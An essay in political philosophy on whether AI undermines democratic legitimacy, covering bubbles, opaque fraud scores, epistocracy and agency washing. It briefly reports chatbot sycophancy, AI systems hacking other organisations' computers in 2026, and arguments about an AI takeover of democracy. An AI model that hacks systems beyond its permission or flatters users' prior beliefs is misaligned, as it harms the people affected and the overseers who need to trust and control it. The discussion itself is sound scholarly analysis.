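People have always taken most of their beliefs from others. Nguyen believes in climate change because of science journalists, who rely on institutions that certify scientists. Even a climatologist must trust statisticians, chemists and programmers. Claire became racist without any involvement from AI, by trusting the people around her as any child would.

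Control over one's beliefs therefore cannot mean working everything out alone, but it could mean that a citizen has a fair chance of finding out when a source is wrong and can then trust someone else. Claire had little control even in this weaker sense before AI came into the story. To show that AI has harmed her, Coeckelbergh would have to compare her with a Claire who has no AI and perhaps hears only from her parents, her neighbours and a local newspaper. A search engine might give that Claire her first chance to find out when these sources are wrong and turn to others.

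Coeckelbergh acknowledges that villages and television channels created bubbles long before social media. He makes the empirical claim that AI creates them faster, on a larger scale and tailored to each individual.

### The evidence for bubbles

Evidence that most people live in bubbles is weak. Nguyen cites two studies from 2016 and 2017. In one, American liberals and conservatives visited the same news sites and spent similar amounts of time on them. In the other, social media seemed to increase people's exposure to the other side. Coeckelbergh cites Dubois and Blank, who argue that people interested in politics use a wide variety of media, and repeatedly says that the argument about bubbles holds only "if and in so far" as they exist. More studies have not settled the matter, partly because researchers define bubbles and echo chambers differently. According to *Modeling the Movement of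 Beliefs* (2025), this has made findings inconsistent and sometimes impossible to compare.

Nguyen adds that data on exposure are evidence only against bubbles, not echo chambers. People in an echo chamber may read their opponents' newspapers every day and trust none of them, so researchers would have to measure trust as well. Averages can also hide a small group of people like Claire. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that AI traps citizens in general, but it doesn't rule out that AI traps some of them.

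### From feeds to chatbots

Coeckelbergh first made the argument about social media and search engines, then extended it to chatbots in 2025. Coeckelbergh argues that because developers make LLMs to produce convincing text, users are likely to adopt an answer without checking it and see no reason to revise it later. There is some evidence that users don't check answers. *Human-AI Political Symbiosis* (Furlanis and Cerovac, 2025) reports a 2023 study in which 70.8 per cent of the participants using ChatGPT relied on its answers, often without investigating further. That study is old by the standards of chatbots, and it did not test whether people could change their minds.

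A feed selects what Claire sees without being asked, whereas a chatbot answers her questions. If she wants to hear the best arguments against racism, she can have them within a minute, and that kind of exposure bursts a bubble. But chatbots can also be sycophantic, which *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* describes as a preference for content that matches prior beliefs. If Claire asks why white people are more successful and the chatbot goes along with the question's assumption, she is in a bubble by herself.

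The worry about statistics applies least well to LLMs, because Claire can ask a chatbot why the homeownership gap exists, and a good answer will mention the parents. The worry about manipulation applies easily, since a campaign can have an LLM write a different message for every voter.

### The case that AI strengthens citizens' judgment

Furlanis and Cerovac accept most of Coeckelbergh's diagnosis but conclude that democracy needs more AI. They think the usual remedies, education and regulation, are not enough. Corrections often fail to reach the people who believed a false story, and the story can still influence those who come to reject it. For example, some parents who learn that the study linking vaccines to autism was fraudulent still hesitate to vaccinate their children.

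Furlanis and Cerovac propose symbiosis as an alternative, an idea that the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider put forward in 1960. People and machines would work closely together towards a shared goal, each improving what the other can do. In weak symbiosis, citizens could manage without AI but use it for particular democratic purposes. In strong symbiosis, the information environment has become so polluted that democracy cannot survive without AI. Furlanis and Cerovac contrast both forms with parasitism, in which AI systems, or for now the companies that own them, gain at citizens' expense.

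Most of this is still only a plan. The main working examples are Nightshade and Glaze, tools that alter digital pictures so that image generators cannot learn to copy an artist's style. They protect artists but do not help voters judge what is true. A more relevant proposal is that AI could detect fabricated videos from patterns in the data that people cannot see.

Coeckelbergh had already described such detectors as part of the danger in 2022. Citizens who cannot trust their own eyes may feel "epistemic shame" at being worse than machines at spotting deception, and leave political judgment to the experts who control the machines. A resident who learns from a detector that a video of the mayor is fake avoids a false belief, but only by trusting something she cannot check. Furlanis and Cerovac also suggest systems that ask users questions to provoke critical thinking. This meets the objection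 better because it leaves the reasoning to the user.

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) suggests that citizens could have AI agents compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with the politicians' earlier statements. If a councillor in the river town claimed that he had always opposed the barrier tax, any resident could quickly check how he voted last year. Politicians who expected such checks might make fewer dubious claims. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament for the public to examine.

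Page also reports an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which those who used AI to investigate political questions became more knowledgeable and better at telling true information from false. Their gains were similar to those from ordinary internet searches, which counts against the idea that chatbots leave citizens worse informed than search engines do, but doesn't show that chatbots are better. The experiment also involved people who were already investigating a question, while Coeckelbergh worries largely about people who see no need to.

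Page's optimism depends on AI agents serving the individual citizen, and on competition and transparency keeping AI companies from slanting what the agents say. Page also describes what could happen under a hostile state. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could watch everyone, including their conversations with chatbots, at a fraction of that cost. People who suspected this might avoid asking questions that could change their minds.

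### What would decide between the two

Citizens can become better informed without gaining more control over their beliefs. If a resident believes all her chatbot's answers, and they are accurate, she will know a lot about the barrier. But she would believe false answers just as readily if the company changed the chatbot to give them.

Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning residents to learn about the barrier from a chatbot, a search engine or only their neighbours. A month later, they would show everyone good evidence against something many residents had come to believe, and record who changed their minds and could explain why. They would also give some residents in each group a wrong figure from their usual source, to see who noticed.

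If the chatbot users did better than the others on both tests, Coeckelbergh's third step would be wrong about that chatbot. If they knew more but were worse at noticing the wrong figure, Page would be right about their knowledge and Coeckelbergh about their control over their beliefs. An epistemic democrat might accept less control in return for more knowledge as long as the chatbot stayed accurate, though Condorcet's theorem would no longer apply if the whole town relied on the same chatbot. A deliberative democrat would have more reason to object, because citizens who cannot question their own beliefs have little to contribute to a discussion.

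The experiment would also need to test beliefs that people care about. A resident loses almost nothing by accepting a corrected figure about a flood barrier. Coeckelbergh points out that Claire's racism is part of the story she tells about who she is, and she may also lose her family's approval if she gives it up. A chatbot that is excellent at correcting figures might not help her change that belief.

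## The view that AI undermines legitimacy through unequal knowledge

People who know things a citizen can't find out can have power over her, even if she has full control over her beliefs. A knowledge asymmetry is a lasting difference in what two parties know that gives one of them power. Critics of AI worry about three such asymmetries. Officials use systems whose reasons citizens cannot inspect. Companies and campaigns know a great deal about citizens, who know little about them. Chatbots select and condense political information for people who cannot see what is missing. None of these requires an AI system to be an agent.

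### A refusal nobody can explain

Suppose a tenant in the river town applies for housing benefit. A program compares her application with thousands of earlier ones and gives it a fraud score of 82 out of 100. An official sees the score and refuses the benefit.

Elected lawmakers passed the benefits law, but that alone doesn't make this refusal legitimate. The office has authority over the tenant because it carries out what the lawmakers decided, so people need some way to check that it did. Christiano holds that democracy must publicly treat people as equals. Applied to public offices, this view supports a principle of publicity with two parts. The office must have a reason that connects the law to the facts of the tenant's case, and she must be able to find out what that reason is.

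The first part is a problem for a fraud score. Police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports car drivers often speed. The tenant's score is like the sports car because it only measures how closely she resembles people the office has caught cheating. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applicants are cheating, and that the program flags 160 of them along with 490 (5 per cent) of the 9,800 honest ones. Only 160 of the 650 flagged applicants, about a quarter, are cheating. The program is statistically useful, since a flagged applicant is about 12 times as likely to be cheating as an average one, but the flag doesn't show whether this tenant is one of the cheaters.

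The second part fails for several reasons that compound one another. The program stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can simply read as rules. Researchers only partly understand why such programs work, and officials and journalists often understand them less. The programs can fail because of details that no person would notice. The company that sold the program may also keep its workings secret.

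Publicity suffers when a program replaces a step that someone used to explain. A camera that matches a driver's face to her licence does not reduce publicity, because a police officer who does the same job cannot say how he recognised the face either. A government could limit the damage by giving public reasons for introducing the program and by letting only people decide appeals. The tenant would then eventually get a proper reason if she appealed. In UOC's interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity recalls that some migrants in the Netherlands made a mistake because their Dutch was poor, and an algorithm treated it as fraud. People in that position are probably among the least likely to manage an appeal.

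### Algocracy

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) extended the worry from single decisions to whole systems of government. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. It doesn't require machines to seize power, and officials may still sign every decision. Danaher argues that people must be able to take part in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for either.

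Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. People traditionally shelve similar items together, such as books with books. Amazon's algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, which reduces waste, but the workers then need an algorithm to find anything. They know what the system is for and that it works. Danaher thinks public decisions require more understanding than this, because treating citizens as equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors behind a decision. They don't need to be able to examine every line of code.

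Keeping an official in charge is only a limited safeguard. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But the official in the tenant's case had the final say and still followed the score. He would have to understand the score to question it, and if he asked an expert to explain it, power would shift from the program to the expert. Danaher also doubts that governments will insist on programs that people can understand, because companies and governments keep details secret, simpler methods may be less accurate, and each program depends on many others. Danaher nevertheless does not recommend giving up the programs, because they can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and with care they might be less biased than officials.

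*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that Danaher's account is too simple, because opacity removes legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. This seems right. If nobody in the river town understands the program that schedules road repairs, its legitimacy may suffer little. But the tenant has a right to contest the refusal, and she can hardly exercise that right without knowing what to contest.

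Approval from most residents would not solve the problem, because a popular program can still leave the tenant without a reason. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Acceptance amounts to legitimacy only in Weber's descriptive sense.

### Companies and campaigns that know their voters

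Companies can gain power over citizens without making any official decision about them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that democratic equality requires everyone to be equally capable of full political participation, which takes more than a legal right. Someone who cannot read the ballot also needs an interpreter. Black (2025), in *AI and Democratic Equality*, adds that people need a fair share of epistemic resources, meaning anything that helps them know facts or know how to do things. Technology companies collect detailed data about people's behaviour, keep the data private and use them to decide what each person sees. The companies can therefore influence what citizens believe, while citizens cannot find out how the companies use the data. Black concludes that citizens and companies are not political equals.

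Black also counts time free from systematic surveillance as a resource for democracy. More than half of American workers have no legal protection if an employer fires them for political views they express outside work, according to research by Anderson that Black cites. An employer who monitors what these workers post could silence them without changing their minds.

Much depends on what counts as a fair share of knowledge. Voters don't know how others are using a company's click records to influence them. They don't need the records themselves to judge the flood barrier, and giving everyone a copy would make privacy worse. Suppose the campaign for the barrier buys data showing that the tenant worries about her rent and her landlord about the value of his building. It tells her that the barrier will keep rents down, and him that it will let him charge more. If the campaign made both claims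 at a public meeting, somebody would notice the contradiction, but only the campaign sees both targeted messages. This is a harm even if neither message changes a vote. Black also objects to such targeting whatever its effect on elections, though mainly because it lets profit and personal preference determine what people see, rather than truth.

Black suggests more openness about data, public training in technology and a public say in how developers design AI systems. Black also suggests letting public institutions control the flow of information according to standards of truth. That would risk replacing one knowledge asymmetry with another, since citizens would depend on whoever ran the institutions.

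### What a summary leaves out

If a resident asks a chatbot about the barrier, she gets a few paragraphs instead of forty web pages. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, worries that AI systems will increasingly influence what people believe is true and worth their attention. Coeckelbergh adopted Wihbey's worry that models trained on the past repeat past opinions. Wihbey is just as worried that people will act on what a model tells them, and that later models will then learn from those people's words and actions. The worst outcome is "lock-in", in which AI keeps reinforcing old ideas and citizens can no longer find out what other citizens think independently of AI.

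Wihbey imagines a region without newspapers, where entrepreneurs launch an AI news service with a tiny staff. It reads government reports, emails people for comments, and publishes stories that are fairly reliable and a bit dull. This may well be better than no news, but the service also decides what counts as news. If it covers the barrier every day and never mentions the drains, residents will go to meetings about the barrier, and the service will find that they care about the barrier.

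Polls that replace people with simulated respondents could have a similar effect. Wihbey describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 estimated American opinion fairly well on many familiar issues but underestimated support for Ukraine after war broke out there in 2022. It also failed to predict that liberals would favour American involvement. Newer models with web access would probably do better on that question, but they would still have little information about an issue that people had only begun to discuss.

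Wihbey thinks this also undermines the effort to make AI fit human values, because if AI has already shaped those values, it is partly being fitted to itself. The proposed remedy is to protect a zone of "organic" thought that machines have not substantially shaped. The start of such a zone is hard to locate, since search engines and recommendation algorithms have for decades influenced what people read. The information scientist Elise Silva has a more practical worry. She told Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, that people who always receive a finished synthesis may lose the ability to compare sources for themselves, which they would need to notice that something was missing from the synthesis.

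### Testing chatbots on party positions

In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models convey parties' positions to voters. They looked for three kinds of failure. A model can distort a position by omitting or inventing parts of it, steer the reader through tone or emphasis, or misstate how certain the evidence is, for example by presenting an unclear position as settled.

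The researchers took 485 party positions from official voting guides to the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands, and used a model to rewrite them in a uniform style. In May and June 2026 they asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where each party stood on an issue, such as military aid to Ukraine. They normally supplied a passage containing the answer, but they also tried five variations. The average scores for Germany were as follows:

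| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| The same statement among four similar but irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of 97% |
| A distant party's position under this party's name | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No passage | 86% |
| A vague statement that hid the position | 85% |
| The clear statement and a conflicting one | 80% |

Three smaller models from other developers judged the answers by majority vote on yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer added unsupported claims. Peters and colleagues combined the scores for the different conditions into an index, using a geometric mean so that one bad result would lower the index more than it would with an ordinary average. Claude scored 91.8 per cent on the German index, GPT 91.3 and Qwen 86.6. The models did best on impartiality, at 98 per cent, and worst on conveying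 the right degree of certainty, at 85 per cent. The Dutch results were somewhat better, and the models ranked in the same order.

The conflicting statements are most relevant to Wihbey's worry. In the German test, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever statement came first, so a voter would have seen no sign of the other. This preference did not appear in the Dutch test. When the passage was vague, the models passed the test of admitting its limits only 61 per cent of the time.

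The score for missing passages makes the models look worse than they were. When the passage was missing, GPT always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen almost always said that the information was missing but often answered from memory anyway, which Peters and colleagues count as a failure. Yet 93 per cent of Claude's answers from memory and 79 per cent of Qwen's matched the party's real position. Many voters would prefer a warning and a probably correct answer to no answer. Unequal treatment of parties is harder to excuse. Without a passage, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the other German parties.

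The models also toned down parties' language, particularly that of Die Linke and the far-right AfD. This finding is less certain, because rewriting the positions had more than doubled the density of words like "massive" and "radical", so some of the toning down may have removed emphasis that the parties never used. However, the models were no more likely to tone down the passages that had grown most. The judges also disagreed more here than on the other tests of impartiality, and no people checked their verdicts. The study supplied the evidence, whereas chatbots in ordinary use often have to find their own sources, so it measured how models condense information but not how they select it.

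### The refused benefit on three accounts of legitimacy

The tenant's case could involve all three knowledge asymmetries. Suppose the fraud program also uses data about her spending that the office bought from a company. The town then votes on whether to keep the program, and many residents consult a chatbot. The chatbot's summary includes the money saved but not the 490 honest applicants flagged for fraud.

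On a procedural account, the result binds the tenant if everyone had an equal say. The chatbot's omission does not change that, as long as residents knew the options and how to vote. The company's data would be a greater problem if the program's supporters used it to gain far more influence over the vote than the tenant had. The unexplained score matters only on versions like Christiano's, which also require equal treatment to be visible when officials apply the law.

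A deliberative democrat has reason to object to all three asymmetries. The tenant cannot respond to reasons that nobody gives her, residents cannot consider an objection they never hear, and a campaign that sends different arguments to different people can avoid defending any of them in public.

An epistemic democrat could accept an unexplained score if it led to better decisions, but secrecy makes that harder to check because officials learn about many of their mistakes from people who contest decisions. The chatbot's omission is more serious because it leaves many voters with the same gap in their knowledge, which weakens the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

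### Why knowing better gives no right to rule

Someone who values democracy for its results might want to let AI make the decisions. David Estlund's work on epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, addresses the same temptation. Danaher reconstructs the argument for epistocracy roughly like this:

1. There is a standard for good political decisions that does not depend on how people make them.
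2. Some people know better than others which decisions meet it.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the power.
4. Therefore, giving power to those who know best makes legitimate decisions more likely.

Estlund accepts that some people know better but denies that this gives them authority over others. He argues that because governments force people to obey, they must be able to justify their power in terms that those people can understand and could not reasonably reject. A hydrologist may know better than anyone how high the river will rise. Residents can still doubt that she is equally good at deciding whether to protect the farmer's fields or the tenant's street, or suspect that the location of her own house affects her judgment.

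Putting an AI system in the hydrologist's place makes the second premise more plausible, but not the third. The system might be better informed than every official in the country, but residents could still ask who trained it, what it treats as a good outcome and how anyone knows that its decisions are better. Investigators can answer the last question for fraud scores by checking a sample of cases. It is much harder to answer for the choice between spending money on catching fraud and spending it on the barrier, because reasonable residents disagree about what counts as the better decision.

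Estlund's objection allows limited delegation. If a program had a public record of opening the sluice gates at the right time more reliably than the night shift, residents of every political persuasion could see the case for using it, and the council could take the job back. But the objection will not convince someone who thinks only results matter. If government by AI would prevent thousands of deaths a year, that person will ask why sceptical residents should be able to block it. The objection also depends on those residents' doubts being reasonable, and they would become less reasonable if the public saw the system make the right decisions for decades.

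### Innerarity's case against an AI takeover

Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, denies that AI would govern better. A government could hand its decisions to AI, but Innerarity expects AI to decide badly on the central questions of politics. Algorithms are good at well-defined problems with measurable solutions. In politics, people disagree about what the problem is and often have to decide without conclusive evidence. Democracy suits these conditions because it lets people criticise and reverse decisions. Innerarity thinks better data and faster computers would not remove this limit on algorithms.

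Part of this argument relies on an outdated description of AI. Innerarity writes about if-then rules and binary categories, and contrasts a child who can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures with a machine that needs a huge number of them. In the later UOC interview, Innerarity still said that people have to spell everything out for machines. But language models routinely interpret ambiguous requests and fill in missing context. A model that read the Dutch migrants' applications might well have guessed that language was the problem.

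The stronger part of the argument is that some political questions stay open even when everyone knows all the facts. If the barrier saves the tenant's street and ruins the farmer's field, no further fact will determine who should bear the loss. An AI system could suggest an answer, perhaps a wise one, but so could any resident. Innerarity holds that a democratic decision ultimately gets its legitimacy from the people's authorisation, not from its quality. This is a claim about who may decide. It supports a conclusion close to Estlund's, but it does not show that limits on what machines can know make a takeover impossible.

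Innerarity also criticises what the interview calls a "democracy of recommendations", in which a government would infer people's wishes from their digital traces, much as Amazon does to recommend products. The tenant's purchases may show that she buys the cheapest vegetables, but not that she opposes higher wages for the people who pick them. She would also have no obvious way to correct the government if it got her wishes wrong.

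### Opaque officials, biased editors and helpful chatbots

Defenders of AI can reply that human officials are opaque too. Even without a program, the official might have refused the benefit because he disliked the tenant's accent, and then sincerely given a respectable reason. Innerarity points out that people can at least ask a bureaucrat for an explanation, though they may not get one. A language model can also give an explanation, but its explanation, like the official's, may not reflect how it reached its answer.

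Each kind of opacity has its own remedy. A court can question the official under oath and punish him for lying. An auditor can rerun the tenant's application through the program with only the postcode changed. If the score falls from 82 to 31, the postcode mattered. Nobody can properly run this test on an official, who would remember the first application. According to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. A program might meet that requirement better than an official does if it is open to such tests, but not if its owner keeps it secret.

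Newspapers also selected the news, often with a bias, and readers could not see what the editors had cut. Wihbey dismisses this comparison as largely beside the point, because he thinks the question is whether machines serve human values. But if editors did the same damage, AI has not made democracy worse in this respect. A better answer is that everyone in town could read the same front page, so a rival paper or a reader could point out what was missing, whereas usually only the tenant sees what a chatbot tells her. But she can ask it what it left out, or put the same question to a different chatbot, and newspaper readers had no such quick way to check.

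AI may also narrow the gap between laypeople and experts. Wihbey grants that it could in theory make citizens better informed than in any earlier era. Danaher considered giving everyone a private AI assistant to explain the systems that affect them, but doubted that this would be enough because large institutions control the data, most people cannot build their own assistant, and users might defer to it. As evidence for the last point, Danaher cited chess teams that paired a person with a computer, where top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to overrule the machine.

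People no longer need to build their own assistant because capable chatbots are widely available, but they depend on the companies that run them. A chatbot can put the tenant's refusal letter into plain language, find the relevant part of the benefits law and draft an appeal. She might once have needed a lawyer for this. But if the office keeps the score and the data behind it secret, the chatbot can't tell her why she scored 82.

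## The view that calling AI an agent misplaces responsibility

The tenant's neighbours might say that an algorithm refused her housing benefit. That leaves out the company that sold the fraud program, the office that bought it and the official who followed the score. Some critics think that calling AI an agent encourages such omissions and so helps those left out. Not all of these critics deny that AI is an agent. Some object mainly to the word's effect on public debate.

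### Borrowed purposes

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) distinguishes two conceptions of agency. The mechanistic conception, which Dai takes from List and Pettit, amounts to List's three conditions for intentional agency. An LLM plausibly meets these conditions, since its parameters and current processing represent the world, its prompt and later training give it goals, and it acts by producing text.

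The volitional conception comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought that human agents not only compare outcomes but also ask what kind of person a choice would make them. A councillor who wants to avoid an angry meeting about the flood barrier might go because she doesn't want to be a coward. Taylor called this strong evaluation. He also thought that agents have purposes of their own, whereas a machine's purposes belong to its users. If one person runs a program to calculate a payroll and another runs exactly the same program to calculate pi, the computer is calculating a payroll for the first person and pi for the second.

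Dai concludes that AI is not an agent in the volitional sense. Dai allows that Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against written principles, might resemble strong evaluation. But people wrote the principles, so the model's purposes are still not its own.

The councillor also got her idea of courage from other people, probably her parents. Dai needs to explain why training makes a model's values borrowed if upbringing doesn't make the councillor's values borrowed. One answer is that she could come to reject what her parents taught her. It is hard to establish whether an AI system could do something similar, and Dai concedes that nobody can prove or disprove that a system has purposes of its own.

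Even on the mechanistic conception, Dai denies that an LLM can be morally responsible, for three reasons. An LLM can write that one option is better without being able to carry it out. It controls single passages of text, but not the pattern that many passages form. And nobody has a clear way to penalise it. The first reason doesn't apply to the campaign group's AI agent, which sends its own letters, but the other two do. The second applies, for example, if each of 4,000 letters accurately describes one benefit of the barrier and none mentions the farmers, because the harm then comes from the mailing as a whole.

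Dai proposes treating ethically significant AI behaviour as the outcome of a political process, one in which people's goals compete. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This turns personal preferences into general rules, but someone who prefers the more cheerful of two letters has not agreed that every letter should be cheerful. In an election, by contrast, the losers may have agreed beforehand to accept the majority's decision. Dai borrows two standards for such processes. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's is that people should help to make the collective decision and then commit themselves to it, and Estlund's is that the procedure should tend to produce good decisions.

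The process also includes decisions about how to use AI. When organisations replaced human translators with AI and asylum cases went wrong as a result, the useful questions were who had made that possible and who could have stopped it. But one can ask these questions without denying that AI is an agent. An elected mayor is also the outcome of a political process, and voters still hold her responsible for what she does.

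### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle think that looking for agency inside a machine or a person is a mistake. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and that ascribing it partly means treating someone as answerable. The anthropologist Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity. If so, it makes no sense to say that AI systems have more and more of it.

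To find out how AI researchers use the word "agent", Timaite and Castelle searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "AI agent" and "language agent". They read the most cited works and followed citations to and from them. They then compared six well-known definitions from 1993 to 1997, checking each for six features. Three concern flexibility: controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. The other three concern accountability: being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act.

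All six definitions included control and design, and five included nothing else. The sixth, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied systems of several interacting agents, also included anticipation and duty. None included praise and blame or a right to act.

Timaite and Castelle find much the same gap in recent work. A 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues discusses the harms of "increasingly agentic" systems without directly defining agency, and an OpenAI white paper from the same year treats "agenticness" as a potentially helpful property. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by attributing its product's actions to the product itself. They would prefer public authorities to license AI agents for limited purposes. California has done this with self-driving cars, and has also withdrawn permission.

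The six definitions that Timaite and Castelle chose as typical can show how researchers used the word "agent" in the 1990s, but not that companies escape blame because of it. Leaving accountability out of a definition isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a biologist who calls a sponge larva an agent also leaves it out.

Another difficulty with treating agency as ascription is that a company could make its chatbot an agent by persuading everyone to treat it as answerable. Critics could then no longer say that the company had misdescribed the chatbot. They could still say that the arrangement was bad, because the chatbot has no money to compensate anybody.

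### Does the wording move blame?

Psychologists have tested whether describing AI as an agent changes whom people hold responsible. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital, and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice and "made an error". The other version emphasised that a company had created the model and described the advice as something the model generated. The students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

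The averages barely differed. The AI scored 50 when the story described it as an agent and 49 when the story described it as an instrument. The company scored 72 and 69 in the same two cases, so it did slightly worse when the story described the AI as an agent, which is the opposite of what agency washing is supposed to achieve.

Petersen and Almor found an effect only when they took into account the students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while more experienced students did not. The same kind of analysis linked the agent version to less responsibility for the company, but that result is hard to reconcile with the averages. The experiment is weak evidence that wording alone protects companies. In both versions, the students held the company more responsible than anyone else.

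*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* also found that people gave an AI system more responsibility when it was described as an artist than when it was described as an artist's tool. But people can hold a machine more responsible without holding its makers less responsible. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people who saw the AI as a leading cause of harm still held the developer causally responsible. When the researchers added a developer to a story, causal ratings of the AI hardly changed, but those of the human user fell. People apparently don't divide a fixed amount of blame between machines and humans, and mentioning another human may excuse a person more than blaming the AI does.

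### AI as an amplifier

In *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2024), the law professor Nathaniel Persily argues that AI helps good and bad actors alike pursue the goals they have always had. Foreign intelligence officers who lacked staff fluent in a country's language can now cheaply produce disinformation in it. A candidate with little money can use AI to produce advertisements and converse with voters online, and so compete with a well-funded incumbent.

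On this view, anyone worried about foreign interference should focus on the foreign government. In the slides *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, Persily says that technology matters less than larger social and political forces. Surveys in 2024 found that most Americans expected AI-generated disinformation to determine the outcome of that year's presidential election. Persily judged that the panic over AI had been a bigger problem for democracy than the fabricated images.

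But amplifying everyone's abilities does not affect everyone equally. Suppose the campaign for the barrier has enough volunteers to write 2,000 letters before the vote, and the campaign against it has enough to write 200. AI makes both ten times as productive. If one letter per household is enough, the supporters can reach all 4,000 households and the opponents 2,000, so the supporters' advantage shrinks from tenfold to twofold. If repetition wins votes, however, the supporters can send 20,000 letters, or five per household, against the opponents' 2,000, and their advantage is still tenfold.

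*AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) warns that AI may worsen the concentration of wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left. AI could do this as an amplifier even if no one's goals changed, so Persily's description is compatible with serious harm. His description also does not show that technology is neutral, a view that Winner rejected.

The amplifier view is less helpful when nobody wanted the result, as when a recommendation algorithm kept Claire in a bubble. It fits AI agents even less well because they choose their own intermediate steps. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. It is hard to see which long-standing goal of either company these hacks amplified.

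### A future that seems to arrive by itself

Talk about AI's future can also hide human choices. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were enthusiastic about AI, ten predicted catastrophe, five criticised both camps and three presented several views.

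Garibay-Petersen and colleagues treat "AI" as what the historian Reinhart Koselleck called a mobilising concept, one that helps bring about the future it seems to describe. They argue that many of the texts present AI as developing by itself, so that people can only adapt or try to limit the damage. The texts also say that change is fast and that someone must act at once. Public deliberation is slow, so urgency favours those who claim to know what is coming, often the companies building AI.

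Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Congress in 2023 that government and industry together could manage the risks of AI. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that such statements let developers take credit for controlling a danger without answering for having created it. Talk of AI's effect on "humanity" also obscures who gains and who loses, because it groups the owner of an AI company with the low-paid workers who label its data, though they have little in common.

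The charge of inevitability fits some of these texts better than others. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems describes an "out-of-control race", but it says that AI laboratories are running the race and asks them to stop. Another of the texts, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that everyone will die *if* people go ahead, which presupposes that they could decide not to. The charge is much stronger against someone who says that AI will transform every job and that workers had better get used to it.

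The technical part of the argument is out of date. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 struggled with arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems, and conclude that confident predictions of rapid progress lacked a sound basis. AI systems have since proved previously unproved theorems. *Us and artificial intelligence* (Guglielmo, Ahrweiler and colleagues, 2025) also risks becoming outdated when it quotes a critic who says that the debate becomes more open-ended if human-level AI "isn't just around the corner".

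The political argument holds even if AI progresses quickly. If engineers tell the river town that a flood will arrive in two days, residents have less time to decide what to do, but they still have to decide whose street to protect first. The flood doesn't give the company that sells sandbags a right to decide for them.

### Rewriting a headline

The critics' advice is to name the people. Timcke (2023) applies it to the claim that IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which leaves out the engineers who built the machine and the money that paid for the technology behind it. One can do the same to the headline "AI manipulates voters". Suppose it refers to the letters in the river town, and that some of them falsely told residents that their street had flooded twice last winter. A fuller version might read:

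> A construction company pays a campaign group to win a vote on a barrier. The group tells an AI agent to write to 4,000 households and checks none of the letters. The software firm that built the agent left out a fact-checking step, the language model's developer allows political persuasion, and the council has no rule against it.

That would not work as a headline, but it includes five decisions that the original leaves out. The construction company had a financial interest in the vote. The campaign group could have read the letters. The software firm could have included the check, and the developer or the council could have set stricter rules. Residents now know whom to question and that permission was also a choice. Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* notes that what people can produce depends partly on how they access a model. Someone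 who uses ChatGPT is subject to its provider's policies, but some open models come without such restrictions.

The rewriting also replaces "AI" with a particular system. Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty*, argue that AI seems like a single autonomous force when debates specify neither the actors nor the type of AI. Bender (2026) similarly complains that the term makes separate, purpose-built systems seem like one thing that can learn flexibly. The complaint is true of fraud scores and face-recognition cameras but less true of LLMs, since the same model can translate a letter, write a program and discuss flood policy.

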